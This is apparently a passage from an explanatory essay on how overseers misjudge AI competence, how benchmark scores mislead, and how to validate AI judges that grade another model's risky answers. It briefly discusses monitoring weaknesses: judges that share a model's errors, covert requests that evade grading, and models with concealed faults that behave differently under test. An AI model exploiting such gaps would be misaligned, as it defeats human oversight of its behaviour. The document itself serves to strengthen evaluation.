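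The researchers also used BERT to model the function. On 492 further pairs, it scored an AUC of 0.81, meaning that, given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, it would rank the two correctly 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 60%, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. So people's inferences are fairly regular, and they depend on what the questions are about. GPT-4 is much more capable than BERT but was worse at predicting what people would infer, scoring 64% when the researchers showed it ten examples.

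Wrong answers influenced people's estimates more than right ones did. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. A right answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise people's expectations of the model in chemistry, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could do chemistry.

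Some of these inferences were wrong. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position each player held in a puzzle about a soccer match. People then expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. They also expected it to do basic arithmetic after it had worked out an economic quantity, and it failed at that too.

### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's expectations matched the actual performance of eight models. For each question, let y be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be the person's estimate that it would be right. The score is:

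yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

People gain credit for being confident when the model is right and doubtful when it is wrong, and α sets the weight of the second kind of credit. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The higher threshold would suit someone for whom a wrong answer has very serious consequences. The researchers scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT to supply the beliefs. The table gives scores for four of the eight models at three thresholds, with the most capable model first.

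| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so more capable models may do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

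This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The best and worst scores at the 99% threshold differ by only 0.013, and the study simulated the choices about whether to use a model instead of having people make them.

The scaling also hides how many questions each model got wrong. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on those questions, so the score is close to people's average doubt about them. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the simulated people gave it a little over a 60% chance of being right, about the same as for Alpaca. But GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong, so an overseer who used each model for everything would still meet fewer errors with GPT-4. The result does support the narrower claim that people were no better at foreseeing the stronger model's errors than the weaker one's.

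Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Those models make fewer errors on questions like these, but it is unknown whether people can predict the remaining errors any better.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge AI as they would judge a student, assuming that it has some general level of ability and that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the model. A wrong answer about colours would then lower their trust in the model's chemistry too.

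For students, the reasoning is sound. Suppose a strong student passes 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student passes 70% and 10%. The weak student is then six times as likely to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 50%). The strong student is five times as likely to pass a hard problem, but only about 1.4 times as likely to pass an easy one. Failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones are therefore the most informative results.

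The trouble starts when people apply the human scale of difficulty to a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

A person with λ = 0 correctly perceives how difficult tasks are for the machine, while a person with λ = 1 assumes they are as difficult for the machine as for a human.

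Researchers gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its failures were almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could do and about a fifth of those that most people couldn't.

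For every ten points of human difficulty, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 points when predicting a person's answer and by about 3.2 points when predicting ChatGPT's. They evidently knew that ChatGPT was different, but they adjusted for only about half of the difference. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, although neither result predicted its other answers well.

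In another experiment, participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times and could learn from experience, because they saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans succeeded 78% of the time on tasks that were easy for people and 23% of the time on tasks that were hard for people, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to choose humans for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones, which would succeed 72% of the time overall, compared with 66% for always choosing the AI.

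People who believe in a single scale of ability have trouble finding the best policy, because they expect an AI that beats humans on hard tasks to beat them on easy ones too. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as an anonymous "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But even with a record for each type of task in front of them, many participants misjudged which tasks to give the AI.

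Professionals can also misplace their trust in a model. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 lost productivity when they misjudged whether the model was competent at a task.

Projection can also make people give up on a good source. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. The answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a reasonable person might make. For a question about which car seat to buy, a reasonable mistake might be advice on where to install one, and an unreasonable mistake might be a comparison of baby foods. After seeing unreasonable mistakes, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after reasonable ones. Yet parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's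 answers as highly useful.

A bizarre error by an AI auditor may be a poor guide to how often the auditor is wrong. An overseer may still find it alarming, as she would in a human colleague, but she would do better to count the auditor's errors than to judge it by the oddest one.

### When errors on one task affect trust on another

In most of these studies, people had to guess how well an AI would do on one task from how it had done on a different one. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) examined a case where participants had less need to guess, because they had seen the AI's record on both tasks.

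The 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. They got a useful tip for one crop, to watch the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to find their own rule for the other. They studied 20 past rounds, which included the AI's predictions and errors for each crop, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In ten more rounds, which counted towards their pay, they made their own predictions and decided, separately for each crop, whether to use the AI's prediction instead.

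In some groups the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. In others it did so for only one crop and made large systematic errors on the other. Its predictions for the crop without these errors were equally good in all groups, so a person who judged each task separately would have used the AI for that crop equally often in every group. The table shows how often people used it for that crop.

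| Crop that the AI predicted well | Kind of errors on the other crop | Used the AI when it was good at both | Used it when it was bad at the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, half the time | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Moderate, every time | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Large, half the time | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Moderate, every time | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop made people use the AI less for the easy one, by 11 points in both comparisons. This hurt their accuracy, since the AI's average error on the easy crop was about 3 units and their own was 8 or 9. Errors on the easy crop had mixed effects on use of the AI for the hard one. The drop from 78% to 73% could be chance, but the rise from 71% to 82% was statistically reliable and surprised the researchers. Seeing the AI do poorly on the easy crop seems to have made people more confident in it on the hard one, perhaps because the contrast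 made it look like a specialist.

In the comparison in the table's second row, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy one, but they still used it less. They also rated it as less reliable and trustworthy overall, and this lower general trust seems to have reduced their reliance on it. An overseer could make the same mistake by relying less on an evaluator because its report on one subject was poor, even if she has good evidence about its work on the subject in question.

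People were better at deciding when to use the AI where they had some skill of their own. When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, participants who could beat it used it for only 10% to 20% of predictions, while those who could not used it for about 55%. When it made such errors on the hard crop, all participants used it less, whether or not they were doing better than the AI. They could tell that the AI had got worse, but without a sense of their own accuracy they could not tell whether it was still better than they were.

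This finding may not apply to overseers. Both crops needed the same kind of prediction from the same weather, so participants had some reason to treat the AI as having one general skill at irrigation. Their only expertise was a single tip, whereas a virologist who uses an AI for virology and statistics would know the boundary between the two fields much better.

### What people think a model knows

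Models usually explain their answers, and the explanations might help people judge when to doubt those answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. It used expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a person is 90% sure of each answer in a set and 60% of the answers are right, the gap for that set is 30 percentage points.

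The gap was much larger for people who had read the model's standard explanations than for the model itself. When people misjudged the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. The models were overconfident too, but less so. They therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey. An overseer who can get a model's numerical confidence has reason to prefer it to her own impression of the explanation, if someone has checked those numbers against marked answers on the same kind of question.

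She might also go by what the source is called. A company can describe its tool as a specialist, and people pay attention to job titles and qualifications in humans. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested such a label with 1,502 American adults. Everyone read advice to fictional patients about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. The researchers attributed the advice to a registered nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT, which they described as a general tool not built for clinical use.

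For the cholesterol and chest pain advice, average credibility on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The human nurse's lead was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two AIs was not. The researchers removed anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so missed labels do not explain the lack of a reliable difference between the AIs. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may benefit from being familiar, or that people already think of general chatbots as competent in medicine. Each participant saw only one source, and a side-by-side comparison might have increased the effect of the specialist label.

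Ignoring the label was arguably right, because it described how the tool was built and gave no evidence of how often the tool was correct.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, and advice that went against them scored 3.12, although both were medically accurate. The gap was larger when the stakes were higher, at 0.48 points for the chest pain question, where a mistake could be fatal, and 0.20 for the cholesterol question. This resembles the preference for agreeing advisers in the Oxford experiments. It would be a harmful habit in an overseer, because reports that only confirm what she expected are the least useful to her.

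Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports Landrum's caution that the study measured how people evaluate health advice, not whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Ratings also may not predict what people will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

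### Published scores as a larger sample

Few overseers have to judge a model from one answer, because they can look up its score on a benchmark of hundreds or thousands of questions. A sample that large limits the effect of chance: if a model gets 80% on 500 questions, chance alone would seldom move the score by more than about 3.5 points either way. But the overseer still has to infer from the benchmark questions whether the model will answer hers correctly, and trust that the score measures what its name suggests.

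SWE-bench Verified shows how the second assumption can fail. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. It was the standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and stopped recommending it. According to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, from the news site The Decoder, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

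These two defects push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect at least 82 of the 500 problems. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score at most about 84%. A model that had seen the problems could score higher by remembering what the tests accept. Near the top of the scale, a few extra points might therefore have reflected better programming or better memory, and no one could tell which from the score alone. SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, also lost its recommendation in 2026 after an audit.

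A model's past scores can be misleading if it memorized the answers, because memorization does not help with new problems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes this point about research that uses language models to simulate people in experiments. If a model matches human answers because the experiment was in its training data, the match is a poor guide to how it will do on other experiments. The paper adds that researchers, too, can mistakenly expect a model's performance to generalize as a human's would.

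Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes instead of a fixed set of questions. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

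Some of the advantage from this is luck. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each one's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score of the 27 will be about 20 points above the true value on average. On the Arena's scale, 20 points correspond to winning about 53% of votes against an equal opponent, a small edge but enough to change places in a close ranking. An overseer who sees only the published score can't correct for this unless she knows how many versions the company tried. Even an unbiased ranking would show which answers visitors liked, and on technical questions those may not be the right answers.

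A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

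Both scores are correct. An overseer comparing Astra with a rival should use 62.7%, which the foundation itself treats as the like-for-like figure. For what Astra can do with good supporting software, 99.9% is the better estimate. Someone who had seen only the lower score could have concluded that more than a third of such puzzles were beyond the model.

### What a score supports on a safety question

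In tests for dangerous abilities, a high score is more informative than a low one. If the model had not seen the questions, a high score shows that it could do those tasks under those conditions. A low score shows only that it did not do them with that set-up, and the Astra results show how much a different set-up can improve performance. An overseer should therefore treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance and it still fell well short.

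Low scores look more reassuring than they are when people assume that a model finds the same things hard as humans do. Someone who watches a model fail a simple biology question may conclude that it could not help with a difficult laboratory protocol. That would be a reasonable conclusion about a student, but for a model whose failures do not follow human difficulty, failing the easy question is weak evidence that it would fail the hard task. The mistake is dangerous because it leads people to underestimate what the model can help someone do.

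Scores for good behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 500 tests. If it misbehaved in 0.6% of such situations, the chance of a clean record would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the overseer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.6%, but that still allows up to 6,000 harmful acts in a million uses. Even this limit holds only if the uses resemble the tests and the model behaves the same way in both, which a model with a concealed fault may not do.

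The scores discussed here bear mainly on one of the head of safety's three opening questions, the one about long unsupervised work. SWE-bench Verified is limited evidence even on that question, because it consists of separate repairs, and a model could be good at those but lose track of a task that lasts several days. The time horizons published by the evaluator METR are more relevant, since they measure how long a task a model can complete. Arena votes and puzzle scores are no evidence that a model lacks concealed faults, since a model with such a fault could still do well on both.

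A benchmark is more useful to an overseer if she has the result for each question as well as the total. Before looking at the results, she can write down which questions she expects the model to get wrong, and then compare. This takes an afternoon and tests how well she can predict the errors of the model she has to judge. If she can't predict its errors on graded questions, she has little reason to trust her sense of where it will fail on ungraded ones.

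## Choosing an AI judge to grade other models

An overseer can compare her predictions with a model's results only if someone has marked the model's answers. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but long written answers need a reader. Suppose a company's head of safety wants to know which of its new model's 20,000 answers to risky requests would help someone do harm. At three minutes an answer, her experts would need 1,000 hours. She could use an AI judge instead, but she would have to choose the judge and decide which of its grades to accept.

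A sensible procedure starts with written criteria for what counts as harmful. Experts apply them to a sample of a few hundred answers, and every candidate judge grades the same sample. The team compares each judge's labels with the experts' and reads the answers where they disagree, because the judge or the expert may be wrong, or a criterion may be unclear. The team then sets a rule for which of the remaining answers a person will review.

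### Settling the criteria

Grading criteria are hard to settle before labelling starts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic graders for a simple task, in which a language model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to start grading but changed them as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another problem was consistency, as one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

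The evidence comes from only nine people and some tweets, but the problem is probably worse for a criterion like "would help someone do harm", which is much vaguer than "is a proper noun". A team can allow for it by treating the first batch of labels as practice. Once the experts stop changing the criteria, they label a fresh batch, and the team compares judges on that batch alone. If the team also adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the experts' labels, it needs another new batch for the final measurement, because a judge will look better on the answers used to tune it.

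Written criteria also help the judge. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a judge's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.627 when it had the scoring guide and at only 0.204 when it didn't. Someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions used in place of the guide, so better short instructions might have narrowed the gap.

### Raw agreement and kappa

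Raw agreement, the obvious measure for comparing a judge with the experts, is the share of answers to which both give the same label. Like an auditor's overall accuracy, it can be high even when the judge misses every harmful answer. If the experts label 95% of the answers harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

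κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The team calculates chance agreement by multiplying, for each label, the share of answers the judge gives that label by the share the experts give it, then adding the results. Here the judge labels 100% of the answers harmless and the experts label 95% harmless, so chance agreement is (1 × 0.95) + (0 × 0.05), or 95%. Observed agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. A judge that always matches the experts has a kappa of 1.

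The next table compares this useless judge with a fairly good one, which detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The useless judge's kappa is zero in every row.

| Harmful answers in the sample | Useless judge: agreement | Good judge: agreement | Good judge: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88.5% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 95% | 96.2% | 0.66 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 96.9% | 0.20 |

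When harmful answers are rare, the useless judge has higher raw agreement than the good one. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but the good judge's kappa drops from 0.77 to 0.20 because harmful answers become rarer, even though the judge works equally well in all three rows. An overseer who compared kappas from different samples could therefore reject the better judge.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its checks on human labels for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Neither alternative would help the safety team. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the judge that labels every answer harmless would score 0.90 on the sample with 5% harmful answers, and its AC1 would be about 0.95. The team would do better to check the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, as with any auditor,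 and to use kappa mainly to compare judges on the same sample.

Published figures can also mislead if they give only raw agreement, some of which occurs by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a test of 21 judges on three datasets. One was MT-Bench, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one or called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for.

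Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. It would have to be 69% to explain the whole gap, but the three labels are reportedly about equally common, which would produce only about 33%. The rest probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. If so, a kappa of 0.51 means that the best judge matched the experts on roughly two-thirds of all pairs. Both 85% and two-thirds would be accurate, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which cases each one leaves out.

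### A separate figure for each kind of question

A judge's rank on one dataset was a poor guide to its rank on another. Ranked by kappa, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness rather than human preference. MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Part of this is noise, because all the MT-Bench kappas lay between 0.38 and 0.51 and a tiny difference could move a judge several places. But the differences on JudgeBench were large. Someone choosing between these two judges by their MT-Bench results would have picked Llama, which scored 0.28 on JudgeBench, over MiniMax, which scored 0.72.

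A judge's reliability can also vary between criteria within a single safety test. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models grade replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. On individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". It is presumably much easier to tell whether a reply refers the user to help than whether it embellishes a delusion. For a team that cared mostly about embellishment, the vote would have been a weak judge despite its good overall score.

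The cases that are hardest to judge may also be the ones that matter most. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models comply with requests that break the norms of research integrity, phrasing them in five ways, one of them covert. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same verdict on 96.3% of the answers overall (κ = 0.94) and on 92.4% of the answers to covert requests (κ = 0.85). Agreement between three human annotators, and between the judges and the human consensus, was also lowest for covert requests. People who want a model's help with something forbidden have good reason to be covert, so an overall agreement rate will tend to overstate a judge's reliability on the cases where a safety team most needs it.

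Claude Opus 4.7 also returned no valid verdict on 4.5% of the answers, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.5. If a judge tends to fail on the most disturbing answers, dropping those cases would make the model being graded look safer than it is, so the team should send them to a person.

Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because language models share many errors. A judge's agreement with itself is weaker still, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always repeated their verdicts when they graded the same items again, but favoured answers because of their position in the pair. Although every pair appeared in both orders, Qwen's choices were 19 points away from an even split between the two positions. The usual remedy is to run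 each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Grading an answer can be as hard as writing one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, each of which took about an hour to create and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure.

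Five of the six models then served as judges. They graded the answers with no reference answer, with one the judge had written, or with one a person had written. The judge either marked a single answer or picked the correct one from a pair, which is easier. The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate. The table gives kappa with the human annotators for GPT-4o, the strongest candidate.

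| Reference answer | Pairs, GPT-4o had been right | Pairs, had been wrong | Single answers, had been right | Single answers, had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A person's | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference answer, GPT-4o graded fairly well on questions it could answer and very poorly on questions it couldn't. When it couldn't answer a question, using its own answer as the reference made no difference or made its grading worse, because that answer was wrong. Human-written references largely solved the problem. With them, Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, could grade better than GPT-4o did without them.

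A team can save time by having a model draft the reference answers, as long as an expert checks every one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human one and 0.61 with an answer from GPT-4o that experts had approved. When the researchers gave them a reference with a deliberate error, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the figure for no reference. The check matters because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had supplied for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

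All of these judges date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at grading for correctness. In Norman and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 0.88. Newer models can answer more questions, so they should grade fewer questions badly. But a high overall kappa doesn't show that they grade any better on the questions they still can't answer.

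Safety work is likely to involve questions that the judge can't answer itself. If the new model is the company's most capable, it may give a correct answer about a laboratory protocol that no available judge could have produced. The judge might then mistake real help for nonsense and label the answer harmless. For such questions the team needs a correct reference answer, which only a specialist can write or check, so the AI judge can't replace the specialist. It can still save the specialist a lot of work, because one checked reference can be used to grade thousands of answers to the same question.

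In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. When another language model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

### Judges that make the same mistakes as the model

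A judge's mistakes can make its grading unfair, because it tends to accept wrong answers that match its own and some models share more of its mistakes than others. In an experiment with nine judges and 39 models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges favour models like themselves, as mentioned in the earlier section on panels.

The models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, first by choosing from a list and then in their own words. The researchers scored the multiple-choice answers against the answer key, which gave each model's true accuracy, and also used them to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the key. The similarity measure has the same form as kappa:

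similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. It matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, however different they are, and would agree on at least 81% if their errors were independent.

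Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate too, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge overrated both models and reversed their order.

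Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists a model that grades "itself or its relatives" among the common faults in such evaluations. Avoiding this fault helps, but models from different companies can also make the same errors. A team can measure this similarity by giving the judge and the graded model a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. Anyone comparing two models should be especially wary of a judge that resembles only one of them.

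When a judge grades a single model, the bias tends to hide errors they share. For example, if both wrongly treat a dangerous procedure as harmless, the model will explain it freely and the judge will approve the explanation. The experts' labels will reveal the shared error only if the sample contains such a case.

### Deciding which grades to accept

A judge with a middling record may still be reliable when it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold. The method sets this threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a promised rate.

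The team first picks how often the judge should agree with people, say 90% of the time, and how sure it wants to be of reaching that rate, also say 90%. It then takes a sample that people have already labelled (Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 cases), and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case. The team starts with a strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels among the few cases that pass. From that count it calculates the highest true disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements. If this upper limit is below 10%, the team lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. It keeps the lowest threshold reached before the limit goes above 10%.

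The upper limit makes the method cautious. If 300 of the labelled cases pass the threshold, a promise of 90% agreement allows the judge to disagree with people on only about 22 of them (7%). Allowing 30 would be too lenient, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would often have fewer than 30 disagreements by luck. If there are no disagreements, a promise of 90% needs 22 cases and a promise of 99% needs 230.

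The method works with any measure of confidence, but a bad measure leaves few cases above the threshold. The probability that GPT-4 assigned to its own verdicts was far too high, with an average gap of about 22 points between confidence and agreement on one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to about 10 points by simulating a group of annotators. They gave the judge a few examples of one person's past labels, asked for its verdict, repeated this with four other people's examples, and averaged the results. If the simulated annotators disagreed, confidence was low. They also saved money by starting with a cheap judge and passing a case to a stronger one only when the cheap judge's confidence was low.

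On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched people's preferences 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective method judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials with different random samples, close to the rate it was designed to guarantee. Simply trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 85% confidence covered 95% of the cases but met the target in only 0.1% of the trials.

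If the head of safety's judge also handled 63% of cases, her experts would have about 7,400 of the 20,000 answers left to read, or 370 hours of work. These answers would be harder to judge than average. People agreed with each other less on the cases that the method left unjudged (82%) than on those it judged (90%), so a single expert's opinion on a case left unjudged is also weaker evidence.

### What the guarantee leaves out

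The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues instead used answers from models that were absent from the labelled sample, the method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials. They did not change the kind of question.

Agreement with experts can fall below the promised level when the mix of questions changes, even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose its accepted verdicts agree with experts 95% of the time on open requests and 70% of the time on covert ones. If 20% of the accepted verdicts in the labelled sample concern covert requests, overall agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. If that share rises to 60% in next month's batch, agreement drops to 80%, and the team couldn't detect the drop from the judge's output. A team can protect itself by fitting a separate threshold for each kind of request,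 which takes more labels, and by having experts label a small new sample from each batch.

Guaranteeing only overall agreement causes a worse problem when harm is rare. If 5% of the answers are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless would satisfy a 90% guarantee. For a safety question, the team should apply the same calculation to the harmful answers alone, counting how many the judge wrongly clears. By the figures above, a judge that misses none of 22 harmful answers would support the claim that it detects at least 90% of such answers. The team would need to label about 440 randomly chosen answers to find 22 harmful ones if 5% are harmful, and about 4,400 if 0.5% are.

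Deliberately adding harmful answers to the sample is cheaper, but the detection rates will be too high if the experts label only answers that at least one candidate judge has flagged, because the sample can't then include harmful answers that all the judges miss. The experts could instead label answers to the most dangerous requests, whether or not any judge flagged them.

Sometimes the overseer wants only the total number of harmful answers and doesn't need to know which they are. She can then accept every grade and correct the total afterwards:

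true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the good judge in the kappa table flags 6.85% of the 20,000 answers, the true share of harmful answers is (6.85 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 5%, which is 1,000 answers. But if its false alarm rate on these requests is really 5%, not 3%, the true share is about 2.5%. When harm is rare, a small error in the rates can change the estimate a lot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version of this correction that can use different rates for different kinds of output.

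Corrections of this sort still need human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge. This limit usually applies to a company about to release a new model, since the newest models are often better than any available judge.

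### When the experts disagree

The experts' labels, which all of this treats as the truth, are sometimes plainly wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated models' analyses of financial reports on qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. After correction for chance, their agreement was close to zero and occasionally negative. A judge can't be validated against labels like these, because an expert chosen at random would fail the same test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues more generally that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth, and notes that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

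The objection holds for only some questions. People can agree closely when the criteria are specific and there is a fact to find. With a detailed scoring guide, the human graders' scores in *FrontierFinance* correlated at 0.99 with each other and 0.97 with the lead expert's. The annotators in *SciIntBench* reached kappas between 0.85 and 0.89. Krumdick's annotators are an intermediate case. They had reference answers to questions that experts had designed to be unambiguous, but all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% with no clear consensus, so their kappas measure how well judges do on cases that people can settle.

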